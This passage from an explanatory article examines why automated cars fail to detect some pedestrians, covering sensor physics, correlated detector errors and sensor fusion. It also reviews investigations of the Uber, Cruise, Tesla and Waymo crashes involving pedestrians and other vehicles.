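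$$(1 - q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

The table applies this to two groups of rare appearances. The first contains 1,000 kinds, each found in one pedestrian in a million. The second contains 10,000 kinds, each found in one in ten million. Each group accounts for 0.1% of all pedestrians.

| Training pedestrians | Kinds missing from the first group | Kinds missing from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 90% | 99% |
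| 1.1 million | 33% | 90% |
| 11 million | almost none | 33% |

Ten times as much data covers nearly all of one group of cases, but it covers the next, rarer group only about as well as the first was covered before. If there are always rarer kinds of cases, the data will never cover them all, a problem known as the long tail.

How much the long tail of rare appearances matters depends on whether a detector needs training examples of a kind of appearance to recognise it. Sometimes it does, as when the search-and-rescue detectors almost completely failed on people lying down because their training data included none. But a man in an unfamiliar costume still has a head and legs, and pretraining on billions of pictures may already have covered something similar, as the gains for children in FOMO-3D suggest. More data and larger models will probably keep lowering average miss rates, but the long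 tail makes it harder to promise that a detector will recognise everyone.

Developers can choose which training data to collect. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding the same kind of data at random. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses a vision-language model to search recordings for rare objects worth adding to the training data. It treats pedestrians as common because nuScenes has 208,240 labelled pedestrians, compared with 11,859 bicycles. A count by class doesn't show that hardly any of those pedestrians are kneeling or wearing a poncho, so someone has to think of searching for those cases.

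## Can more kinds of sensor, or avoiding every obstacle, solve the problem?

More training images can't help a camera that received almost no light from a dark coat. One way round this limit is to add sensors that work differently, such as lidar, radar and thermal cameras. Another is to have the car avoid anything solid, whether or not its software recognises a person. Both make the car less dependent on recognising people in camera images. But what the extra sensors detect of a pedestrian also varies, and a car that only avoids objects still can't tell whom to give way to.

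### Lidar returns thin out

Lidar brings its own light, so shadows, street lamps and darkness hardly affect it. It also measures distance, so software won't mistake an adult crouching at 20 m for someone standing at 38 m. But its beams spread apart as they travel. The number that hit a person is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{W H}{Z^2\,\theta_h\,\theta_v}$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the person's width and height, $Z$ is the distance, and $\theta_h$ and $\theta_v$ are the angles between neighbouring beams, across and vertically, in radians. For a lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart across and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the formula gives these numbers of points:

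| Distance | Adult standing (0.5 × 1.7 m) | Child standing (0.3 × 1 m) | Adult lying end-on (0.5 × 0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 350 | 123 | 62 |
| 50 m | 56 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 m | 14 | 5 | 2 |

In the example camera's image, the standing adult at 100 m still covers more than 200 pixels. Fourteen points show that something is there and how far away it is, but a signpost with a bin beside it might produce a similar pattern.

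Clothing also affects how far away a lidar can detect a pedestrian. Light scattered by cloth spreads out, so the share that reaches the lidar falls with the square of the distance. If the dark cloth from the headlamp example reflects one fifteenth as much of the lidar's infrared light as the pale cloth, a lidar that can only just detect the pale cloth at 200 m loses the dark cloth beyond about 52 m. But many black dyes reflect infrared well, so a coat that looks black to a camera may be bright to a lidar.

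*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors on the nuScenes dataset. A pedestrian counted as found if the detector placed them within 2 m of their true position. The camera detectors found 52 to 57% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors 63 to 85%. Distance affected the camera detectors more, while posture and speed affected the lidar detectors more. The lidar detectors did better with moving people than with people who were standing, sitting or lying down.

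This may be because lidar detectors often merge several sweeps. In the merged data, a walking person leaves a trail, while a motionless person looks more like street furniture. Whatever the cause, a camera may more easily detect someone standing still in daylight, and a lidar someone walking in the dark.

### Radar echoes and body heat

A radar measures speed from the change in frequency of its echo, which is $2v/\lambda$ for an object approaching at speed $v$. Car radars typically work at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength $\lambda$ is 3.9 mm, so a woman walking straight towards the car at 1.5 m/s shifts the frequency by about 770 Hz. The tracker doesn't have to work out her speed from successive positions. But radar measures only how fast she moves towards or away from the car, which is almost zero when she crosses at a right angle.

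A person's echo is also weak. Its power falls with the fourth power of the distance, because the radio waves spread out on the way to the person and again on the way back. If a car reflects 100 times as much as a pedestrian, a plausible ratio, a radar that can just detect the car at 200 m can detect the pedestrian only up to about 63 m.

The echo also fluctuates, because it is the sum of reflections from the torso, arms and legs, which reinforce or cancel one another depending on how far each has travelled. When an arm swings 1 mm closer to the radar, the round trip shortens by 2 mm, or half a wavelength, which can turn reinforcement into cancellation. A small turn of the body or part of a step can therefore change the echo a great deal. According to *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the data set, radar returns are even sparser than lidar's and less precise in position. They can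 also merge with echoes from nearby metal, which may be why Toyota's manual warns about people standing on manhole covers.

A thermal camera needs no outside light, because it records the infrared radiation that every surface gives off. What it needs is a difference in temperature. The radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which gives the following contrasts if cloth and background radiate equally well:

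| Scene | Clothing | Background | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 15 °C | 5 °C | +15% |
| Warm evening | 30 °C | 30 °C | 0 |
| Road in full sun | 35 °C | 50 °C | −17% |

The same reversal happens when a pedestrian walks into a headlamp beam, but here it depends on the weather and the time of day. Her face and hands may still stand out on the warm evening. A thick winter coat causes a different problem, because its surface is close to air temperature.

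### Do the sensors miss the same people?

The simplest way to combine sensors is to run a separate detector on each. If the car responds whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses only the people that both detectors miss, but it also responds to every false alarm from either one. If it responds only when both agree, most false alarms disappear, but it misses anyone that either detector misses. Both kinds of error matter in practice. On the KITTI driving data, *VaLID* (2024) found that lidar detectors beat camera detectors overall but produced many false alarms, while the camera detectors found some objects that a lidar detector missed.

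If a camera detector misses 5% of pedestrians, a lidar detector misses 10%, and the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of pedestrians. Requiring both to detect a pedestrian would raise the miss rate to 14.5%.

But perhaps 4% of pedestrians are so hard to detect, for example because parked cars almost hide them, that both detectors miss them every time. The camera detector then misses another 1% of pedestrians and the lidar detector another 6%. If these additional misses are independent, they add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the joint miss rate, which comes to about 4%. That is eight times the 0.5% expected if all the misses were independent, although neither detector has become worse.

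In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) argues on behalf of the chip maker Intel for two redundant subsystems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely by itself. If each goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures and the failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test each subsystem to that level in a few months, whereas nobody could test the whole system for 100 million hours.

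The saving in test driving disappears if even a few failures have a common cause. If one in every thousand of the camera subsystem's failures also affects the radar and lidar, the two subsystems fail together about once in ten million hours, roughly ten times as often as in Weast's calculation. Testers would need to observe thousands of camera failures, at 10,000 hours each, to find out whether the share is that high, so checking that the failures are independent takes about as much driving as assuming it was meant to save.

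Different software isn't enough to make errors independent. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different designs and different training data. Errors in even the most dissimilar pairs had a correlation of about 0.6. If one classifier missed 5% of objects and the other missed 10%, that correlation would mean both missed the same object 4.4% of the time. Giving the classifiers different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but didn't make the errors fully independent. The tests used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, so the exact figures don't apply to cars.

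In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes driving data and recorded which labelled objects each one found. The table compares the share of objects that both missed with the share expected if their misses were independent.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
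|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All classes, up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All classes, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| All classes, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| All classes, over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Some of the overlap in what the two detectors miss occurs because distant objects are hard for both sensors, but distance can't explain all of it, since the overlap appears within every distance band. Compared with what we would expect if the misses were independent, the overlap is largest close to the car, where the number of objects missed by both detectors is nearly twice as high.

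The miss rates look alarming mainly because of the scoring, which counts many pedestrians as missed even though a car would brake for them. Cao and colleagues required a detector's box to overlap the true one by 30% when seen from above. For a pedestrian's box 0.7 m wide, an error of 40 cm in one direction fails. Their lidar detector, TransFusion-L, found 49% of pedestrians under this rule, but 85% in tests by Kuznietsov and colleagues, who allowed an error of 2 m and accepted boxes with lower confidence.

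A second sensor helps even by this strict rule. The lidar detector found 49% of the pedestrians and the camera detector found another 13.7%, so together they found 63%.

Different kinds of sensor on a car can fail together. They sit within a metre or two of one another, so a van that hides a child from the camera usually hides the child from the lidar as well. The detectors that interpret their output may also share training data. In the search-and-rescue experiment, the lidar, colour and thermal sensors all recorded people lying down, but even the detector that combined all three failed on them when its training data had included no one in that position.

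### How much does fusion gain?

Most current fusion detectors combine camera and lidar data before either has been reduced to a finished list of objects. BEVFusion, a widely used design, turns the camera images and the lidar points into two grids of features, both laid out as if seen from above. To place the image features on the grid, it estimates how far away each part of the image is. It then stacks the two grids, and another network detects objects in the result. Weak evidence from both sensors can add up to a detection that neither would have produced alone.

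In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) measured the gain on nuScenes with both clean and degraded data. They blurred patches of the camera images to imitate a fogged or dirty lens, and deleted lidar points at random to imitate bad weather. The scores are average precision out of 100 over all classes, not just pedestrians.

| Data | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Both |
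|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.6 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Soiled cameras | 20.9 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| 60% of lidar points removed | 35.6 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 90% of lidar points removed | 35.6 | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Adding cameras to lidar raises the score by less than four points when the data is clean, but by 16 when nine-tenths of the lidar points are missing. An average over good conditions therefore understates how much a second sensor helps in bad ones. The gain can also be larger for pedestrians than for all classes together. This was the case for FOMO-3D on motorways, where adding camera detections to lidar raised the pedestrian score by about ten points.

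Fusion software can also make better use of the sensor data it already gets. Cao and colleagues gave four fusion detectors a map of how reliable each sensor tends to be at each distance and direction. This raised average precision by up to 1.3 points, though the most adaptive detector gained almost nothing.

In *Descriptor* (2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues extended the same kind of test with a data set called Occluded nuScenes, which adds simulated dirt, water, haze and scratches to the camera images. Its accompanying software can switch off one of the five radars, shift radar points by up to a couple of metres, or remove every lidar point in a chosen direction. One BEVFusion detector's score fell from 56.6 to 48.6 on the altered data.

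Occluded nuScenes simulates dirt on a sensor, which is a different kind of occlusion from a van hiding a pedestrian. When dirt covers one sensor, another can still record the person, but a van blocks every sensor on that side of the car. The simulated weather is also simpler than real weather. The software removes lidar points at random, regardless of distance, while real fog removes distant returns first and adds false ones near the car.

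Some faults affect the combined sensor data even though each sensor seems to work properly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives calibration errors and delayed data as examples. If a camera has twisted half a degree on its mount, the software places image features 35 cm to one side at 40 m and 70 cm at 80 m. At 80 m, the pixels showing a pedestrian no longer line up with her lidar points.

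### Could cameras alone be enough?

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that in 2021 the company stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long criticised lidar as too expensive. In a January 2026 talk reported by New India Abroad, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". In his view, cameras already record enough information, and the difficulty is extracting it.

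There is good evidence for part of the case for using only cameras. When a detector misses a pedestrian in a camera benchmark, someone has usually drawn a box around that person in the same image, so the image contained the information needed to find them. Miss rates on the Caltech street videos also fell enormously without any change of camera, and people drive mainly by eye. Cameras are cheaper than lidar, which matters because serving the American market would take millions of vehicles, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out. A safe system that reaches more streets sooner could prevent more deaths than a slightly safer one that few cities can get. Engineers who use one kind of sensor also don't have to decide which kind to trust when readings conflict.

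The argument for relying on cameras alone is weakest at night. Software can combine pixels and successive images to make a dark coat easier to detect at 80 m, but it can't recover light that never reached the camera. By day, sun glare can also hide people, and the US investigation of Tesla's software covers this problem. Lidar and radar would still work in many of these conditions.

John Krafcik, who used to run Waymo, disputes the comparison with human drivers. In comments reported by Electrek (2026), he argued that human vision is far more capable than a car's cameras and described Tesla's system as short-sighted. How short-sighted a system is depends on its cameras. A person with normal eyesight can resolve details about one-sixtieth of a degree across. Each pixel of the example camera covers about twice that, so the camera captures an adult at 80 m in about as much detail as a driver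 sees in an adult at 160 m. A camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would match the eye, and would do so over the whole image, whereas a driver sees sharply only in a small area at the centre of gaze. Limited sharpness is therefore a weaker objection to cameras in general than darkness and glare are.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues more broadly that "weak sensing" runs into a safety ceiling well before a car becomes much safer than a human driver (Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026)). Waymo (2026) also concludes from more than 200 million miles of driving that cameras aren't enough. Those miles show that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can work at scale, but finding out whether the same car would fail without lidar would require comparing the two. Waymo is addressing cost with a cheaper set of sensors,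 and its sixth-generation system still has all three kinds (Waymo).

Both companies are defending what they sell. Extra sensors have a physical advantage, particularly at night, but that doesn't show how many crashes they prevent. Elluswamy is right that better software could fix the problem when the detector misses a person who is plainly visible in the image.

### Avoiding anything solid

A car can avoid hitting a person without recognizing them as a person. An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. Software can build this map directly from lidar data. If a beam reflects off something 30 m away, the cells it crossed are free, the cell where it reflected is occupied, and the cells behind that are unknown.

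Because single measurements are unreliable, the software keeps a probability for each cell and updates the odds with every beam:

$$\text{odds} \leftarrow \text{odds} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a cell is occupied, based on a single measurement. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 when a beam ends in the cell and 0.4 when a beam passes through it. A cell that starts at 50% reaches 93% after three beams end in it. If the pedestrian then walks on, seven beams have to pass through the cell before its probability falls below 50%. With one beam per sweep and ten sweeps a second, she leaves a trail of cells that stay marked as occupied for 0.7 seconds. Giving each measurement more weight shortens the trail but also makes false obstacles more likely.

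Newer software uses a neural network to predict the cells from camera images. Kim, Dumont and colleagues (2025) note in *MobileOcc* that the data sets for training such networks on driving scenes treat people as rigid boxes. They built a data set for robots in crowds that instead fits a flexible body model to each person, with cells as small as 2 cm. A car that keeps a metre away from everyone has less need for details such as the position of an elbow.

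Avoiding every obstacle is attractive because "solid" is much easier to specify than "pedestrian". A man in a dinosaur costume, a kneeling worker and a woman under a large umbrella all occupy space, so a lidar-based map can register them without training examples of them. The map's unknown cells are also useful because they mark where a hidden child might emerge.

The map still depends on the sensor data. If a dark coat returns no points, the cells it occupies may stay empty. A network that predicts occupancy from images has to learn what solid things look like, so unfamiliar appearances can mislead it too. Someone lying down is a further problem, because the software has to separate obstacles from the road. If it misjudges the road's slope by half a degree, its estimate of the road's height is off by 35 cm at 40 m, which is more than the height of a person lying there, about 30 cm.

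### Which differences does a car have to recognise?

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, asked which kinds of object a car must tell apart. Instead of starting with the classes in existing data sets, they derived an answer from German traffic law:

1. They listed what the law requires of a driver and which objects each requirement concerns. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, a driver must let pedestrians cross.
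2. They merged objects with identical requirements and kept the others apart.
3. They split these groups further where a collision would be more serious or where movement is harder to predict, as it is with children and animals.
4. They added familiar types, such as trees and walls, that make labelling easier.

The law alone produced 39 categories, about half of which are places and other things a car can't collide with. Safety added six more, which makes 45, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 49. By comparison, nuScenes has 23 classes for object detection.

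Most confusions between the legal categories would lead the car to break a rule, and Mori and colleagues found only two cases where a cautious guess would be enough. They also point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. The scheme explains why avoiding solid objects isn't enough, but it rests on one country's law and the researchers' judgement, and nobody has shown that a car using it drives better.

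The need to give way shows most clearly why a car must distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. A car that uses an occupancy map only to avoid collisions could drive past a woman waiting at a crossing. If it instead gave way to every upright object, it would wait indefinitely at a crossing with a litter bin beside it. The legal passing distance can also depend on what the car is passing. In German towns, drivers must leave at least 1.5 m when overtaking a pedestrian or cyclist, but may pass much closer to a bollard.

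Lidar can get returns from things that are best ignored, such as a plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust or a pile of leaves, because braking hard for them could cause a rear-end crash. Mori and colleagues therefore separate obstacles that would probably injure someone in a collision from those that wouldn't. If the software can't tell which kind it has detected, it is usually safer to brake, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023 when it detected occupied space it hadn't classified.

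Prediction is harder when software doesn't classify objects. Some occupancy software estimates a speed for each cell, which is enough to extend the path of anything already moving, but not to predict that a person standing still may start walking. A planner could assume that every stationary object might start moving at walking pace, but then the calculation for the child behind the van would apply to every post and bin. With a gap of 1 m, the car could go no faster than 13 km/h.

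A car can use the occupancy map to avoid collisions and the detector to decide what deserves extra caution. If the detector misses someone, the car may still brake because of the map, but later. A woman who starts 2 m outside the car's path and walks towards that path at 1.5 m/s enters it after 1.3 seconds. If the software responds only then, a car moving at 48 km/h has already travelled 18 m, which is its entire stopping distance.

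## What does the record on public roads show?

After a crash, investigators can use an automated car's logs to reconstruct what each sensor recorded and how the software interpreted it, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. They have published these reconstructions for two crashes in which an automated car hit a woman on foot, one in Tempe in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both cases the sensors detected the woman well before the impact.

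### Vehicle, bicycle or unknown object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry, and street lamps lit it. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. Uber's software was driving, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

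The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, worked out the sequence from the car's data. The table is based on its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
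| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when the radar first detected her, about 110 m away. The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it did not use those positions whenever the object's label changed. Instead, it treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane with the traffic. None of these predictions had her crossing the road, although she was walking across it the whole time.

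The lost history mattered because the car could just have stopped in time if the software had predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that she would keep walking into its lane. At that point the car was about 48 m from her. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

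### What the labels don't explain

The car's system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB doesn't explain why the labels changed. The woman's bicycle may have contributed, since a person pushing one looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. Distance may also have contributed, because a lidar gets few returns from a person 100 m away.

Several of Uber's design choices made those changes far more dangerous:

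- The software discarded an object's history when its label changed.
- It treated an unknown object as an obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.
- It made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still extend such a person's measured motion, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label.
- In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act.
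- If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a detector's confidence threshold. In this crash, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause, with a 0.4-second brake delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 47 km/h.

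Uber had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The board said that Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators also contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

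Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which no longer had the one-second pause and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber told the NTSB that this version correctly classified the woman at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

This result suggests that the sensor data were good enough to recognise her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on the case its engineers had studied most closely. The company had also made other changes, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from keeping her tracking history.

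### A pedestrian the car stopped tracking

The San Francisco crash happened at about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. That car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m.

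Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and released the findings with an investigation by its law firm (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, then combined the two accounts into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table draws on Exponent's findings and Koopman's paper.

| Time relative to impact with the Cruise car | Event |
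|---|---|
| −38.3 s | The car detects the woman, labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 s | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 s | The car drops her track, and later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.3 s | The car labels her correctly for the last time |
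| −0.25 s | The car commands braking and steering at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| +1.78 s | The car stops |
| +1.83 s | The car starts moving again |
| +8.8 s | The car stops for good |

For 35 seconds, the software classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly. Then the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof, and within a second the track broke up. Very few training images can show a person tumbling off a car, so this may be an extreme case of an unfamiliar posture. The published report isn't enough to confirm that, because Cruise blacked out much of the technical detail.

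Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman treats this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. He calls the problem a "vanishing pedestrian". The car had tracked a woman until another vehicle hit her a few metres away, but its software didn't account for the possibility that she was still nearby.

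The car braked because its software had detected occupied space ahead, much as an occupancy map would, even though it had no reliable track of the pedestrian. But the software didn't issue the brake command until more than half a second after she landed in the lane.

Exponent concluded that a collision with the pedestrian "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But it also calculated that the car would have stopped short of her if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman correctly concludes from this figure that stopping was physically possible, but the pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before impact, so the software would have had no time to detect her there.

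Even a braking command one-tenth of a second after she landed would have reduced the impact speed from 30 km/h to about 12, assuming braking at 7 m/s² and a brake delay of about 0.2 seconds. The car could also have slowed earlier. Koopman points out that it sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had already detected her at that stage, so a better detector wouldn't have changed the car's speed.

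### Why the car moved off again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over to the side of the road, depending partly on where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the front of the car hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidars. The software relied on an outdated track that placed her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact and pulled the car over.

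The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again and reached 12 km/h. It stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

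According to Exponent, the intermittent labels didn't cause the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so losing the label "pedestrian" didn't change its response, but losing the dragged woman's position did. In Tempe, by contrast, the label determined which way the software predicted the woman would move. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on how the rest of the software uses it.

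Exponent was working for Cruise, and the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Exponent's main findings are still quite unflattering to Cruise, and Koopman drew harsher conclusions from the same material.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles (16 million to 160 million km). It reported that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software.

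### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The record on Tesla is less detailed and concerns a different kind of system. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance, despite its name.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031. It had received reports of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD drove into sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA.

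By March 2026 the list had grown to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) explains that the upgrade could lead the agency to seek a recall.

The alleged defect involves both the cameras' poor performance in glare and the Tesla software that is supposed to detect when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no warning until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never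 detected it.

A last-moment warning is of little use. Exponent cites research showing that drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 56 to 83 m. Drivers may respond faster by day, but may well be slower if they have been relying on the software.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla began developing that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the updated warning software.

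The latest known step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July in which the agency asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asks for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Tesla's answers could provide the measurements missing from the public debate over cameras and other sensors. NHTSA is examining six more incidents, according to its opening document for the engineering analysis.

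These crashes show that glare and dust can make a camera system fail in ordinary traffic. They show much less about pedestrians, because only one of the nine is known to have involved a pedestrian. They also don't establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine cases, because the public file doesn't include the distance FSD drove in such conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage.

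The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records further limit what the public can find out about such cases.

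### A child crossing near a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary, video-based account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She then crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo car coming the other way. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

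The agencies differ slightly on the details. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue. Both agencies describe a child who ran or hurried out from behind a vehicle.

Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before hitting her. If so, the car hit her because it had too little room to stop, like the car approaching the child behind the van in the earlier example, and not because it failed to detect her.

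Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that in Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph (23 km/h). By the braking formula, if the human driver also started at 17 mph and braked at the same 7 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph would come from starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner. But the comparison leaves out what an attentive driver might have done earlier, such as slowing down on seeing a queue of parents' cars outside a school.

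A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. The distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds:

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 15^2 - 0^2 = 225$$

A car that can brake from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can, braking equally hard, stop from 15 mph in a shorter one. If the car had been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance ahead, and had reacted in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 m earlier.

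NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question concerns planning more than detection. The NTSB is also investigating and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier case in which a Waymo car made contact with a child.

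### Do Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do?

Investigations can explain individual crashes, but they can't show whether automated cars hit pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do. Kristofer Kusano and other researchers at Waymo compared the two in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the researchers expected of human drivers in the same areas.

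The expected number comes from police records, adjusted for injuries that are never reported to the police and for the streets where Waymo operates. These adjustments are open to criticism, especially since Waymo's own staff made them. But even if the expected number were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 84%, instead of 92%.

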